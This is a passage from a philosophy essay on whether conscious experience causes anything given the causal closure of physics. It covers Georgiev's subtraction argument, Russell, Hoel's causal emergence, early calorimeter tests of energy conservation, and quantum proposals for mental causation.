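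People may confuse being fixed with being bypassed because they imagine the past forcing the future. In *On the Notion of Cause, with Applications to the Free-Will Problem*, Bertrand Russell argues that people are compelled when circumstances prevent them from doing what they want or make them do what they want to avoid. A cook who wants to let go of a handle and does so is not compelled, even if a physicist could have calculated the wish beforehand. This is a good answer to the fear that determinism makes people puppets, but it doesn't show that the wish helps cause the action. A lamp could also light up just before every action without causing any of them.

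### Random kicks

Georgiev would not agree that determinism is beside the point. He calls it "indispensable" to his proof that an experience produced by a classical brain does nothing. To show why, he adds a random term Γ to his toy equation:

x‴ = −x″ − 4x′ + 5x − x³ + Γ

At the start and after each unit of time, a random draw sets Γ to 1, 0 or −1 with equal probability. Between draws, Γ changes linearly from one value to the next. A run of 20 time units has 21 draws, so the chance that a second run has the same draws is (1/3)²¹, or about one in ten billion. The difference between two runs will therefore almost certainly not be zero.

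But the two runs would differ even if neither had anything to do with consciousness. The table shows four runs from the usual starting values of 1, 2 and 3, using one step of 0.1.

| Run | Label | First value of Γ | x‴ at the start | x″ at time 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | conscious | 1 | −6 | 2.4 |
| B | conscious | −1 | −8 | 2.2 |
| C | not conscious | 1 | −6 | 2.4 |
| D | not conscious | −1 | −8 | 2.2 |

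A is 0.2 higher than both B and D in the last column. Since A and B are both conscious, the difference between A and D need not be an effect of consciousness. A and C have different labels but the same kicks, and their values in that column are equal.

One might object that if the kicks are truly random, there is no fact about which kicks a brain would have received in the other case, so nobody can hold them fixed. The comparison should then be between probabilities. Medical researchers do the same when they test a drug. Patients vary for all sorts of reasons, so researchers compare the recovery rate of a treated group with that of an untreated group. In the toy system, x″ at time 0.1 is 2.4, 2.3 or 2.2, each with a probability of one third, whichever label the run has. In general,

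Pr_case 1[Φ(t), W(t)] − Pr_case 2[Φ(t), W(t)] = 0

because the equation that gives the probabilities contains no term for the experience Ψ. This is what closure amounts to when the laws are chancy.

The difference is zero unless consciousness affects either the outcome or its probability. Suppose that in a conscious system Γ starts at 1 with probability 1/2, at 0 with probability 1/4, and at −1 with probability 1/4. The average starting value of x‴ is then −6.75 instead of −7.

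| | Consciousness is not in the equations | Consciousness is in the equations |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic laws | Same outcome with and without it | Different outcomes, as with the term L |
| Chancy laws | Same probabilities with and without it | Different probabilities |

The subtraction argument depends on whether physics is causally closed, not on whether it is deterministic. Determinism only makes the subtraction easier to do.

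Georgiev partly concedes this in his Theorem 3, where he states that if a quantum brain produces a distinct mind, that mind is not guaranteed to have any effects. He notes that the difference between two runs need not come from the mind. But he argues that chance leaves room to add the postulate that the mind chooses the outcome of each random quantum jump in the brain. The result would be a form of interactionism.

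He dislikes this postulate for three reasons. He says one might as well suppose that fairies emerge from the brain and choose its next state. He also objects that nothing in the theory explains why Alice's mind acts on Alice's brain and not on Bob's, and that people have no idea which of their neurons are about to fire, which is odd if they are choosing them. The last objection is the weakest, because people often choose something without knowing the details. A person who decides to throw a ball selects a set of muscle contractions without being able to name the muscles.

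The postulate has a further problem. Suppose the state of the cook's brain gives the hand a 90 per cent chance of letting go, and the mind makes the final choice in keeping with those odds. About 900 in a thousand such cooks would let go, the same as if they had no minds and their brains jumped at random with those odds. The mind would then settle each case without making anyone more likely to let go. An interactionist who wants to say that people let go *because* it hurts probably needs the pain to raise the odds, and closure rules that out.

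### What quantum identity adds

In Georgiev's own theory, the conscious mind is the quantum state of the brain. A quantum state assigns a number, called an amplitude, to each possible outcome of a measurement, and the square of the amplitude's size is the probability of that outcome. According to Theorem 4, a mind identical to such a state affects the physical world and has free will.

The first part follows from the identity, as in Theorem 2, so quantum mechanics adds nothing to the mind's effects beyond what the identity theory already implies under deterministic laws.

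For Georgiev, indeterminism adds free will, which he defines as the capacity of a physical system to make genuine choices among at least two possible outcomes. On his account, randomness is how free will appears to an outside observer. He imagines Alice making a hundred unbiased choices between 0 and 1. The sequence looks random to Bob, but Alice knows that she chose each number.

But the mathematics would be the same if nobody chose anything. Georgiev accepts that the equations have no symbol for whoever makes the choice, and gives the example of a chess game. A description of only the pieces would show them moving unpredictably, although the players choose the moves. Treating a quantum jump as a choice by the system that jumps is therefore an interpretation added to the physics. This interpretation also makes free will very common, since a single particle with two possible outcomes meets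 the definition.

The theory assumes a good deal more:

- The quantum state really collapses to one outcome. On theories without collapse, such as the many-worlds interpretation, a deterministic equation governs the whole universe, and Georgiev says that Theorems 1 and 2 then apply.
- Every quantum state consists of experiences, including the states of things outside brains.
- The brain regularly separates from its surroundings, in the quantum sense. Two systems that have interacted often share a single joint state, and neither then has a state vector of its own. On this theory, neither would have a mind of its own.

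No measurement can fully reveal an unknown quantum state, which would fit the fact that no instrument can measure what a burn feels like. This match is only weak evidence for the theory, because many things that nobody takes to be feelings are also impossible to measure.

### Laws that run both ways

Determinism usually brings to mind a past that fixes the future. In many physical theories, the later state also fixes the earlier one. Take the weight on a spring, with a mass and stiffness of 1, which starts at rest at q = 1. After one unit of time its position is about 0.540 and its momentum about −0.841. Those two numbers are enough to recover the start:

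q(0) = q(t) cos t − p(t) sin t ≈ (0.540 × 0.540) + (0.841 × 0.841) ≈ 1  
p(0) = q(t) sin t + p(t) cos t ≈ (0.540 × 0.841) − (0.841 × 0.540) = 0

Russell used this symmetry to argue that fundamental physics contains no causes at all. In his example of bodies moving under gravity, equations relate the bodies' positions at different times. Given the positions at two instants, one can calculate them at any other, earlier or later, so the future "determines" the past in exactly the same sense as the past determines the future. Nothing in the equations marks one state as the cause and another as the effect.

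He also argued that no small event guarantees another. Someone puts a penny in a ticket machine and expects a ticket, but an earthquake might upset the machine first. For the cause to guarantee the ticket, it has to include more and more of the surroundings, until it is so large and detailed that it will never happen twice. The philosopher Fernandes makes the same point with billiard balls. When one ball hits another, the motion of the second also depends on no other ball getting in the way.

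Many things can cause a death, while a given cause seems to have only one result. Russell attributes this difference to describing the death vaguely and the causes precisely. If the cause is "drinking a dose of arsenic" and the effect is the whole state of the world five minutes later, one cause has many possible effects.

He applied this to mind and brain, supposing that each brain state goes with exactly one state of mind and vice versa. The state of the mind then determines the state of the brain just as much as the reverse, though people often conclude that the mind is "subject" to matter. In theory, someone could work out the whole history of a mind without mentioning matter, and then deduce what the brain must have been doing.

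The argument depends on a perfect match between mental and physical states, which most non-reductive physicalists reject. If a pain can have many different realizers, the brain state determines whether there is a pain, but the pain doesn't determine the brain state. Russell accepts that the dependence would then be one-sided, but adds that it would still be logical, like a sum's dependence on the numbers added, and would not mean that matter acts on the mind.

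Russell delivered *On the Notion of Cause* as a lecture in November 1912, and a century later Price, in *Where Would We Be Without Counterfactuals?*, still described it as both influential and controversial. It is controversial partly because, if physics contains no causes, then neurons do not cause hands to open either, at least not in virtue of the fundamental laws. That would put pain and neurons on an equal footing, but it would not satisfy someone who wanted pain to have effects.

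### Determinism without closure

*Causal Stance* (Ohmura and Kuniyoshi, 2026) tries to keep both Russell's point about physics and causes by distinguishing physical descriptions from causal ones. In physics, f = ma relates force, mass and acceleration without making any of them the cause. An engineer who wants to change the acceleration changes the force, and writes a := f/m, where := means that the left side depends on the right but not the reverse. Similarly, heating a room changes the thermometer's reading, but altering the reading doesn't heat the room.

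On this account, determinism belongs to physics, and closure can only be stated in terms of causes. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi object that Kim treated the two as the same. They are easy to confuse. According to Gibb, David Papineau states the completeness of physics as the claim that "all physical effects are fully determined by law by prior physical events". This wording includes both determinism and a direction of time.

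Ohmura and Kuniyoshi use the distinction to defend Donald Davidson, who held three claims that look inconsistent:

- Mental events cause physical events.
- Wherever there is a causal relation, there is a strict law.
- There are no strict laws about mental events.

They take the second claim to mean that whatever happens must conform to physics, and read the other two as claims within a causal model. The physical variables in such a model can depend partly on mental ones, so closure is false in it. In the physical description of the same system, each state still follows from the one before.

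They are right that determinism does not imply closure, but the case against Kim is weaker. His closure premise also has a version for chancy laws, so closure cannot simply be determinism. Even if physics contains no causes, he needs only the claim that neural activity causes the hand to open, which belongs to the causal description and which hardly anyone denies. Given that claim, the question of what the pain adds comes up again within the causal description. The proposed answer is the model with a second law for the higher level, but it still has the problem of where the brain stores the sequence of symbols that the second law governs.

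### An exclusion problem for epiphenomenalists

Time symmetry also creates a problem for epiphenomenalist dualists, who avoid Kim's exclusion problem by denying that pains have physical effects. Bradford Saad's *An exclusion problem for epiphenomenalist dualism* (2020) argues that they face an exclusion problem of their own, because determination and influence are symmetrical in a wide class of physical theories. Saad adds that solving this problem interferes with their solution to Kim's.

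Let P₁ be the physical state that accompanies the cook's pain, and P₂ the state a moment later, when the brain sends the motor command. Both states include the surroundings. If the laws are reversible, P₂ determines P₁. On the epiphenomenalist's view, a law of nature ties P₁ to the pain. P₂ would then also be sufficient for the pain, although it comes afterwards.

The epiphenomenalist holds that P₁ causes the pain and that P₂, the later motor command, does not. If being sufficient by law for an event is enough to cause it, then P₁ and P₂ both cause the pain, even though P₂ comes after it. If it isn't enough, then the fact that P₁ is sufficient by law for P₂ doesn't by itself show that P₁ causes the motor command, or that the pain has nothing left to do.

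An epiphenomenalist can consistently reply that causes do not come after their effects, which rules out P₂ as a cause of the pain. But the direction of causation must then come from something other than the deterministic laws, such as a direction built into time itself. The epiphenomenalist is then no longer relying on physics alone to show which states are causes.

### Are zombies finely tuned?

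Brownstein (2025), in *On the Causal Efficacy of Qualia*, tries to use determinism against zombies. He imagines a billiards player who happens to sink every ball with one stroke. If someone traces the balls backwards, the cue ball's starting position and speed look ordinary, but almost any other values would have led to a different result. The information about the final state is hidden in the exact starting values.

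According to Brownstein, a zombie world is like this. Its inhabitants write and talk about experiences that they have never had. If the experiences did not put that information into the world, it must have been hidden in the precise starting positions of the particles. He proposes a test:

1. Take a world in which people talk about their experiences, and run the laws backwards to its initial conditions.
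2. Change the starting positions of the particles slightly and at random, within the probabilities that quantum mechanics allows.
3. Run the laws forwards again without any experiences.

He predicts that the zombies will no longer talk about experiences. He also imagines an island whose inhabitants have been zombies from birth, and thinks they would be extremely unlikely ever to come up with descriptions of what experience is like.

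The test has no control group. If closure holds and someone makes the same small change in a world that does have experiences, the particles in both worlds move in the same way from the same new start. Any change that ends talk about experience in the zombie world therefore also ends it in the other. In the toy system, moving the starting value of x from 1 to 1.01 changes x‴ from −7 to about −6.98 on both the "conscious" sheet and the "not conscious" sheet. The particles would move differently in the two worlds only if experiences helped to steer them. Brownstein believes that they do, and proposes that they guide particles in David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics. But then the test depends on closure being false, so it can't be evidence against closure.

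The result would also depend on how far back the change was made. If it came one second before the cook said "that hurt", the cook would most likely still say it, since nerve signals don't usually depend on the exact position of every particle. If it came before the Earth formed, there might be no people to talk about experience, or about billiards.

It is also unclear whether talk about experience needs a special starting point, as the lucky stroke does. Many different starting points can lead, through natural selection, to animals that track and report their own states. Brownstein is right that an epiphenomenalist must explain why people's words fit their experiences. But the island example does not settle whether such words would arise without experiences, which is the question in dispute.

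### When a coarse description carries more information

Whether the laws are deterministic and reversible matters a great deal to one reply to Kim. In 2013 the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and two colleagues proposed a theory of causal emergence, in which a coarse description of a system can carry more information about causes than a detailed one. If so, the neurons need not exclude the pain as a cause, and the pain might even be the better cause.

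The theory uses a measure called effective information. Imagine setting a system to each of its possible states equally often and recording the state that follows. Effective information is the number of bits that the later state gives about the earlier one. Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, writes it as

EI = (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂ n

where n is the number of states. "Determinism" here is a number between 0 and 1. It is 1 if every state has only one possible successor, and 0 if what follows is completely random. Degeneracy is 0 if every state leads to a different successor and 1 if they all lead to the same one.

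In a system with four states and the rule 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 1, each state has one successor and no two share a successor, so determinism is 1, degeneracy is 0, and EI = 1 × log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The rule is reversible, since anyone who knows the present state can work out the previous one. No grouping of the states can have a higher EI, because three groups can have at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and two groups at most 1 bit.

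Now suppose that states 1, 2 and 3 all lead to state 1, and state 4 leads to itself. The rule is still deterministic, but it isn't reversible, because a system in state 1 might have come from any of three states. If all four starting states are equally common, the next state is 1 three quarters of the time and 4 one quarter of the time. The entropy, a measure of how varied the results are, is

¾ log₂ (4/3) + ¼ log₂ 4 ≈ 0.311 + 0.5 = 0.811 bits

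Degeneracy is 1 − 0.811/2, or about 0.594, and EI is (1 − 0.594) × 2, or about 0.81 bits.

We can group states 1, 2 and 3 as A and call state 4 B. The rule becomes A → A and B → B. It has no randomness, and A and B lead to different outcomes, so EI = 1 × log₂ 2 = 1 bit, about 0.19 bits more than the detailed description has. The states in A all lead to 1. If a pain is likewise a group of neural states that all lead to letting go, it could carry more information about what happens next than any detailed description of the neurons.

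### Where the extra information comes from

The whole gain of 0.19 bits in this example comes from a change in how often each starting state occurs. Setting the four detailed states equally often puts the system in A three quarters of the time, but setting A and B equally often puts it in A only half the time. If the coarse description keeps the original proportions, its effective information is 0.81 bits, the same as that of the detailed description.

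Hoel defends these equal weights against critics by arguing that nobody testing a light switch weights "on" and "off" by how many arrangements of atoms correspond to each. But he agrees that a theory of emergence shouldn't depend on the choice of weights, and his revised version replaces effective information with two simpler quantities. The sufficiency of a cause is the probability of the effect given that cause. Its necessity is 1 minus the probability of the effect if one of the other possible causes had occurred instead.

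In the second four-state system, every state is fully sufficient for its successor. State 1's necessity for its successor, which is also state 1, is only 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, because two of the other three states (2 and 3) would also have led to it. The same goes for states 2 and 3. State 4 has a necessity of 1, so the average is 0.5. In the coarse description, A and B are both fully sufficient and fully necessary for what follows. Hoel adds sufficiency to necessity and subtracts 1, which gives 0.5 for the detailed description and 1 for the coarse one. Changing the weights doesn't remove the gain here, because A and B are necessary for their successors however often each occurs.

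Hoel gives the example of a thermostat that reads 20°C. The temperature of the room was necessary for that reading, but the exact arrangement of particles was not. This is close to Yablo's reasoning about the pigeon that pecks at red things.

The revision also detects cases that the first version missed. In one, eight states form two groups of four, and each state leads at random to a member of its own group. Effective information is 1 bit for both the detailed description and the two groups, so the old measure shows no gain from grouping, while the new measure shows one. The gain shrinks as each state becomes more likely to lead to itself, and disappears when every state is certain to do so.

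The revised theory has different implications for exclusion than the 2013 version. In 2013, only the description with the most effective information counted, which reversed Kim's argument by allowing a coarser description to exclude the neurons. Now several levels can each contribute, and the coarse ones add to the detailed one without replacing it.

Other critics object, according to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), that picking the grouping with the most effective information does not ensure that the grouped rule matches what the system does. In the four-state cycle, for example, states 1 and 2 could form one group and 3 and 4 another. From the first group, the system stays half the time and leaves half the time, so the grouped rule implies that it has a 50 per cent chance of being in the first group two steps later. In fact it never is, since 1 leads to 3 in two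 steps and 2 leads to 4. Later work also requires the groups to predict the detailed states to a set accuracy, and Hoel now discards groupings that are inconsistent with the underlying system.

A review of the field, *Emergence* (2025), notes that researchers must choose how to group states before they can apply the theory, which limits its use in practice. Even so, one team used it to study networks of interacting proteins in more than 1,800 species, and generally found more causal emergence in multicellular organisms than in single-celled ones. The revised theory has a similar limitation, since it depends on choosing one path from the finest description to the coarsest.

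### Reversible physics leaves no gain

A complete description of a deterministic and reversible world is like the four-state cycle. Every state has one successor and one predecessor, so a coarser description has no randomness or overlap to remove. Hoel accepts that there is no causal emergence in such a case. If the physics of the universe is like this, then pain, temperature and everything else above the lowest level add no causal information to the fullest description of it.

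The second four-state system can become reversible if the description includes its surroundings. Under reversible laws, states 1, 2 and 3 can't all lead to the same complete state. If the system ends in state 1 each time, some trace of where it started must remain in the surroundings, perhaps as slightly different patterns of heat. With that trace included, the four starting states lead to four different results, and the later state gives the full 2 bits about the earlier one. The grouped description still gives 1 bit, so grouping now loses information instead of gaining it.

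Determinism therefore matters to this reply when combined with reversibility and a description that includes the brain's surroundings. A brain described without its surroundings can show causal emergence even under deterministic laws, because many of its states may lead to the same next state. A critic will say this shows only that the description left something out.

Hoel has two answers. One is that nobody knows whether the final physics will be free of randomness, and that chaotic systems can magnify even a small amount of it. The other is that a description with no uncertainty would have to cover the whole universe, and the notion of a cause disappears there, because testing whether one thing causes another requires an experimenter to change the first from outside, and nothing is outside the universe.

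The second answer reaches Russell's conclusion by a different argument, and it defends the causal role of pain only to the extent that it also undermines the causal role of neurons. If the description of the whole universe contains no causes, nobody can use it to show that C-fibres open hands and pains do not. To say that C-fibres cause anything, one has to describe a smaller system, such as a cook and a pan, and at that scale groups of neural states may count as causes too.

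The claim covers only pains that are groups of neural states. If the feeling of pain is instead something further that the brain produces, it isn't part of any such group, and the theory gives it no causal role.

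## Does anything outside physics move the brain?

Georgiev's subtraction and Kim's exclusion argument both rely on causal closure, but neither gives evidence for it. If closure is false, the cook's pain could be distinct from everything in the cook's brain and still make the hand open, as interactionists believe. Logic can't settle whether closure is true, because the idea of a ghost that moves furniture isn't contradictory. People who accept closure need evidence about what makes physical things move, including the parts of the brain.

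### From colliding particles to nerve cells

In *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain* (2005), David Papineau traces how scientists came to accept closure. Descartes believed that nature conserves the total "amount of motion", which is mass times speed, regardless of direction. A mind could therefore change the direction of particles in the brain without breaking this law.

Leibniz replaced this law with the conservation of momentum and of kinetic energy. Momentum has a direction, so turning the particle from east to north changes its momentum. Leibniz also held that matter changes its motion only when other matter hits it, and under his laws the earlier state of the physical world determines the later one. He still held that the mind is not physical, and thought God had arranged for minds and bodies to keep in step without affecting each other.

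Newton's physics again left room for minds to affect matter. It allowed forces that act without contact, such as gravity, and set no limit on how many kinds there are. His followers added magnetic and chemical forces, along with vital forces in living things and mental forces in thinking ones. Nothing in the theory prevented a mental force from arising spontaneously.

By the middle of the nineteenth century, physicists had concluded that every force conserves the sum of kinetic and potential energy. As two planets move apart, gravity slows them and their kinetic energy becomes potential energy, which turns back into kinetic energy when they fall together again. A mental force would also have to conserve this sum, so it would have to follow strict laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007), the phrase "nervous energy" is a relic of the Victorian idea that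 minds store potential energy.

Papineau thinks the decisive evidence came later, from physiology. In the twentieth century, researchers learned much about the inner workings of cells, including nerve cells, and found nothing that required more than ordinary physics and chemistry. By the 1950s only a minority of scientists still believed in special mental forces, and philosophers began to publish arguments for physicalism that depend on closure.

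Closure also depends on what "physical" means. If the word covers only what today's physicists recognise, closure is probably false, because they are likely to discover new fundamental things. If it covers whatever the final physics will contain, nobody yet knows what closure excludes. Papineau, who credits this dilemma to Carl Hempel, suggests that "physical" could mean "neither essentially mental nor biological". Closure then implies that someone could in principle identify a complete cause of the cook's letting go without using mental or biological terms.

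### Dogs and people in calorimeters

Physiologists tested whether living bodies conserve energy by shutting animals and people in calorimeters, chambers that measure heat. If a body gives off exactly as much energy as it gets from food, no other source can be adding much.

The German physiologist Max Rubner, in *Die Quelle der thierischen Wärme* (1894), reported 45 days of measurements on dogs. He used the nitrogen and carbon a dog gave off to calculate how much protein and fat it had burned. On one day, a dog that had eaten 350 grams of meat excreted 10.1 grams of nitrogen, which meant it had got about 263 kilocalories from protein. Fat supplied another 111, for a total of 374. Rubner also measured the heat the dog gave off in a chamber that day: 291 kilocalories passed into the walls, 22 into the ventilating air and 67 into evaporated water. The total was about 380, or 1.7 per cent more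 than he had calculated.

Rubner ran seven series on different diets. The measured heat ranged from 3.15 per cent below the calculated heat, in a two-day fast, to 1.2 per cent above it. His overall figure of 0.47 per cent below is the unweighted average of the seven percentages. Comparing total measured heat with total calculated heat gives a shortfall of about 0.3 per cent. On single days, the two could differ by almost 4 per cent.

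Lusk, in *The Elements of the Science of Nutrition*, called the results "a triumphant demonstration" of the conservation of energy. Rubner himself wrote that the law did not need this proof. If the experiment had failed, he would only have regretted that physiologists could not yet control animal processes precisely enough. He would therefore have blamed a discrepancy on his methods before considering a vital force, though this does not make his measurements less reliable.

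At Wesleyan University in Connecticut, Atwater and Rosa, in *A New Respiration Calorimeter and Experiments on the Conservation of Energy* (1899), described a chamber in which a man could live for days. They first tested it by heating a coil and burning alcohol inside, and it recovered the expected heat to within about 0.1 per cent. In January 1898 a man spent four days there on a fixed diet, mostly reading and sleeping. The instruments were so sensitive that the observer noticed when he turned over in bed. The daily averages were:

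| | Kilocalories a day |
|---|---|
| Energy in food | 2,717 |
| Lost in faeces and urine | −291 |
| Stored as body fat | −171 |
| Released from the body's own protein | +20 |
| Expected heat | 2,275 |
| Measured heat | 2,310 |

The man gave off 35 kilocalories a day more than expected, a difference of 1.5 per cent. That is about the energy in four grams of body fat. In a less accurate experiment, a man pedalled a stationary bicycle connected to a dynamo, and the measured heat was 2.7 per cent lower than expected. Atwater and Rosa mention later experiments that accounted for about 99 per cent of the energy. They thought it would "perhaps be unwarranted" to say that they had completely demonstrated the law of conservation of energy in the human body.

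These margins are small enough to exclude a soul that supplies a tenth of the body's energy, but far too large to exclude one that slightly changes the activity of neurons. An error of 35 kilocalories a day is a steady power of about 1.7 watts. Changing the voltage across a typical neuron's membrane by ten millivolts takes less than a trillionth of a joule, so 1.7 watts could do this more than a trillion times a second. A daily energy balance would also miss a mental force that took energy from the brain and returned it within minutes.

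### What conservation leaves open

Even a perfect energy balance would not prove that physics is causally closed. Papineau accepts that a special mental energy could obey the conservation laws, so he argues separately that there is no such energy. Gibb replies that Papineau's argument needs two more premises. One is that nothing can redistribute energy or momentum without supplying some. The other is that something non-physical could help determine a physical effect only by changing the amount of energy or momentum or by redistributing it.

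A collision shows that the premise about redistribution adds something to the conservation laws. Suppose two balls of equal mass fly towards each other at the same speed and bounce apart without losing energy. Conservation of energy and momentum requires them to leave at equal speeds in opposite directions, but it allows them to leave along any line. Normally the forces between the balls and their exact point of contact determine that line. If a mind determined it instead, total energy and momentum would not change. The philosopher C. D. Broad suggested in 1925 that minds prompt transfers of energy between physical events without supplying any.

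A mind that did this to the balls would still override the ordinary laws of force. So the case for closure must rest on evidence that those laws hold in the brain, as well as on the conservation of energy and momentum.

J. Brian Pitts, in *Conservation Laws and the Philosophy of Mind* (2020), questions whether we may assume that energy and momentum are conserved in the brain. Energy is conserved where the laws are the same at all times, and momentum where they are the same in all places. If a non-physical influence broke this uniformity inside someone's head, conservation would fail there but still hold elsewhere. Anyone who assumes without testing that conservation holds in the brain is therefore assuming that no such influence exists. The calorimeter experiments did test it, but only coarsely.

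### A mental link in a physical chain

E. J. Lowe (2000), in *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism*, points out that an interactionist can accept causal closure as philosophers usually define it. Suppose a brain event is sufficient for a hand movement 100 milliseconds later because it causes a non-physical pain, which causes the movement. The movement has a sufficient physical cause, as closure requires. It isn't overdetermined either, because the brain event causes it only through the pain.

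Kim's version of closure rules this out, since it requires a physical cause at every time at which the movement has any cause. Lowe thinks this version goes well beyond the evidence. If physiologists find a sufficient cause in the brain 100 milliseconds before the movement, they have not shown that there is another at 90 milliseconds, let alone at every moment in between. An even stronger principle, that no physical event has a non-physical cause, would refute interactionism only by assuming it is false.

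Papineau's definition requires a sufficient *immediate* physical cause, one that does not work through a mental link or anything else non-physical. Physicalists need this form of closure, so the evidence has to support it in this form.

When physiologists trace a bodily movement back through the brain, they find many separate chains of neural events that converge on it. Lowe suggests that the mental link, such as a decision or a desire, might connect these chains. He gives the example of a man killed by a falling slate. The death is a coincidence if the wind dislodges the slate just as he happens to pass, because two independent chains of events met, but not if a neighbour set a tripwire to make it fall.

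The chains that lead the cook to let go are physically connected, however, because they all start at the hot handle. Neurons are also wired together, and years of growth and practice have shaped the wiring. A movement looks like a coincidence only if these facts are ignored, so Lowe's proposal needs cases in which they don't explain why the chains converge.

Bradford Saad's delegatory dualism (2025) also puts experiences in the causal chain. On this view, physical states delegate some of their causal work to the experiences they generate. The cook's brain state would produce the pain, and the pain would produce the motor command. If the pain has the same effects the neurons would otherwise have had, every signal arrives exactly when physics predicts. Georgiev's subtraction would then give zero even though the pain was a cause. For the same reason, no recording of neurons could provide evidence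 of the delegation.

### Removing an obstacle

Gibb, in *The Causal Closure Principle*, argues that a mental event could matter to a movement without being one of its causes. Suppose a barrier stands between a flying rock and a vase. Someone presses a button that blows up the barrier, and the rock breaks the vase. On many theories, a cause has to pass something on to its effect, such as energy. Nothing passes from the button to the vase, so on these theories pressing the button did not cause the breakage. But the vase would have survived if nobody had pressed the button. The causes of the breakage were therefore not sufficient for it, even together, so closure is false even for an event like a vase breaking.

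This is awkward for Kim, who thought that a cause must produce its effect. Gibb uses the idea to propose a form of dualism. In her example, Fred has pins and needles, and a neuron is about to make his hand move. His desire to keep still would stop the neuron, but his stronger desire to move the hand prevents the weaker desire from doing so. Like the button, the stronger desire removes an obstacle to the movement rather than producing it.

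A physicalist can revise closure to say that earlier physical events fix every physical event, either by producing it or by removing obstacles. The vase example does not refute this version, because the button and the explosion are physical. Fred's desires would be a counterexample if they were non-physical, but Gibb's example doesn't show that they are non-physical.

Her model should also have observable results. When Fred's desire to keep still prevails, it stops a neuron from firing. If the brain's physical state alone does not explain why the neuron failed to fire, someone recording from the neuron could in principle discover this. If the physical state does explain it, the case does not violate the revised version of closure.

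### Looking for an extra force

The best argument for closure is therefore inductive. According to Gibb, Papineau defends it in two ways. Forces that once seemed special have turned out to be combinations of a few basic ones, so a mental force would probably turn out the same way. And a special force acting on nerve cells should have left some sign, but detailed research has found none.

Gibb grants this for the sake of argument and objects to what Papineau infers from it. A dualist could also question the evidence, and say that physiologists find only ordinary forces in a nerve cell in a dish because no mind is acting on it. But cells in a conscious brain have the same kinds of membranes, channels and chemical messengers as cells in a dish. A force that acted only on cells in conscious brains would be unlike any force that physicists know. That makes such a force improbable, though it is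 weaker evidence than having looked for the force in conscious brains and found nothing.

A small influence from outside physics would also be hard to detect. When a signal reaches a synapse, the junction between two neurons, it releases a chemical messenger only some of the time. Suppose physics gives a 30 per cent chance of release and pain raises it to 31 per cent. To detect the difference at one synapse with reasonable confidence (three standard errors), an experimenter would need about 38,000 signals with pain and 38,000 without. The experimenter would also have to show that nothing physical had changed, although pain always comes with changes in the brain. Physiologists measure release probabilities rather than calculating them from basic physics, so they could easily mistake such a small shift for normal variation.

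A small shift in each synapse's chance of release could still move a hand. With a million such synapses, physics alone would lead to about 300,000 releases, give or take 460. The pain would raise that to about 310,000, far outside the normal variation. So a mind could act too weakly for anyone to notice at a single synapse and still have a reliable effect. But the more synapses are involved, the easier it should be to detect the effect in their combined activity. Physiologists have good evidence against strong mental forces and weaker evidence against weak ones spread across many synapses.

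### Minds and quantum outcomes

Interactionists have often looked to quantum mechanics for a place where a mind could act. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, mention three proposals on which consciousness could have causal power:

- Karl Popper and John Eccles located the mind's influence in the indeterminacy of synapses.
- Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff connect consciousness with quantum processes in microtubules, which are tiny protein tubes inside cells.
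- Tom Froese's irruption theory holds that a person's motives make a difference where the physical state of the body leaves the outcome open.

Lowe called interactionists like Popper and Eccles "an unrepresentative minority". They have to answer the objection that the causal closure of physics applies to probabilities too. If physical laws fix the odds of an event, a mind that changed those odds would violate the laws.

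Froese expects the influence of motives to appear from outside as unpredictability. The more an action comes from the person's own motives, the less the earlier state of the body should determine it, and the more varied brain activity should be. Researchers can measure this variation, but a physicalist also expects brain activity to be more varied during complicated, motivated behaviour than at rest, so finding this would not favour Froese's explanation. Unpredictability alone also would not explain why the cook's hand reliably opens when it hurts.

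David Chalmers and Kelvin McQueen proposed a different role for consciousness in 2021. In their theory, consciousness makes a quantum state collapse to a single outcome but does not choose that outcome, which follows the usual odds. Physicists disagree about what causes collapse, or whether it happens at all, so the theory offers an answer to an existing open question in physics.

In the simplest version of the theory that consciousness collapses quantum states, a conscious state can never be in a superposition, a quantum combination of alternatives. This version fails because of the quantum Zeno effect, in which frequent collapses prevent a system from changing. Over short times, the chance that a system leaves its state grows with the square of the time. Suppose an unconscious brain has a 1 per cent chance of becoming conscious in a tenth of a second. If collapses divide this time into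 ten parts, the chance in each part is 0.01 per cent, or about 0.1 per cent in total. With continual collapses, an unconscious brain would never become conscious. Chalmers and McQueen conclude that more complicated versions, which allow brief superpositions of conscious states, are compatible with the evidence. They suggest that experiments with quantum computers could test some of them.

If pain triggered quantum collapses, it would have something to do, but it would not steer the cook towards letting go, because the outcomes would still follow the usual odds.

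The brain's warmth is a further problem for theories in which neurons maintain superpositions. When particles in a superposition interact with their surroundings, the superposition quickly stops having observable quantum effects, a process called decoherence. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that this takes between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds for neurons and microtubules, while the processes that matter for thinking take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second. Even the longest of these decoherence times is ten billion times shorter than the fastest of those processes. Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszyński replied in 2002 that Tegmark had not modelled Penrose and Hameroff's theory correctly, and recalculated the time for microtubules as 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, still at least ten times shorter than a thousandth of a second.

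Decoherence counts against the idea that neurons carry out long quantum computations. It does not remove chance from the brain, because it doesn't select one outcome on its own. A mind that selected outcomes at synapses would not need lasting superpositions, so the main objection to this idea is still that the mind would change the probabilities quantum mechanics predicts.

### Would closure make consciousness impossible to study?

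Kleiner and Hartmann (2021), in *The Closure of the Physical, Consciousness and Scientific Practice*, argue that researchers who study consciousness should give up closure, because no experiment could distinguish between two theories that obey it. The argument has four steps:

1. Researchers have to store the result of an experiment somewhere, such as on a hard disk, on paper or, briefly, in the sound of a spoken word.
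2. Physical facts fix what is stored. Two copies of a disk cannot hold different data if all their magnetic regions match.
3. A theory of consciousness that obeys closure changes nothing in what the natural sciences say, or will eventually say, about physical events.
4. Two such theories therefore agree about every physical event, including those in the storage device, so they allow exactly the same results.

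Kleiner and Hartmann conclude that the closure of the physical is unscientific, and that a theory of consciousness must explain how consciousness affects the reports people give. They apply this argument to identity theories, functionalism and illusionism as well as epiphenomenalism. The argument doesn't apply to Chalmers and McQueen's theory, in which consciousness changes how physical states develop.

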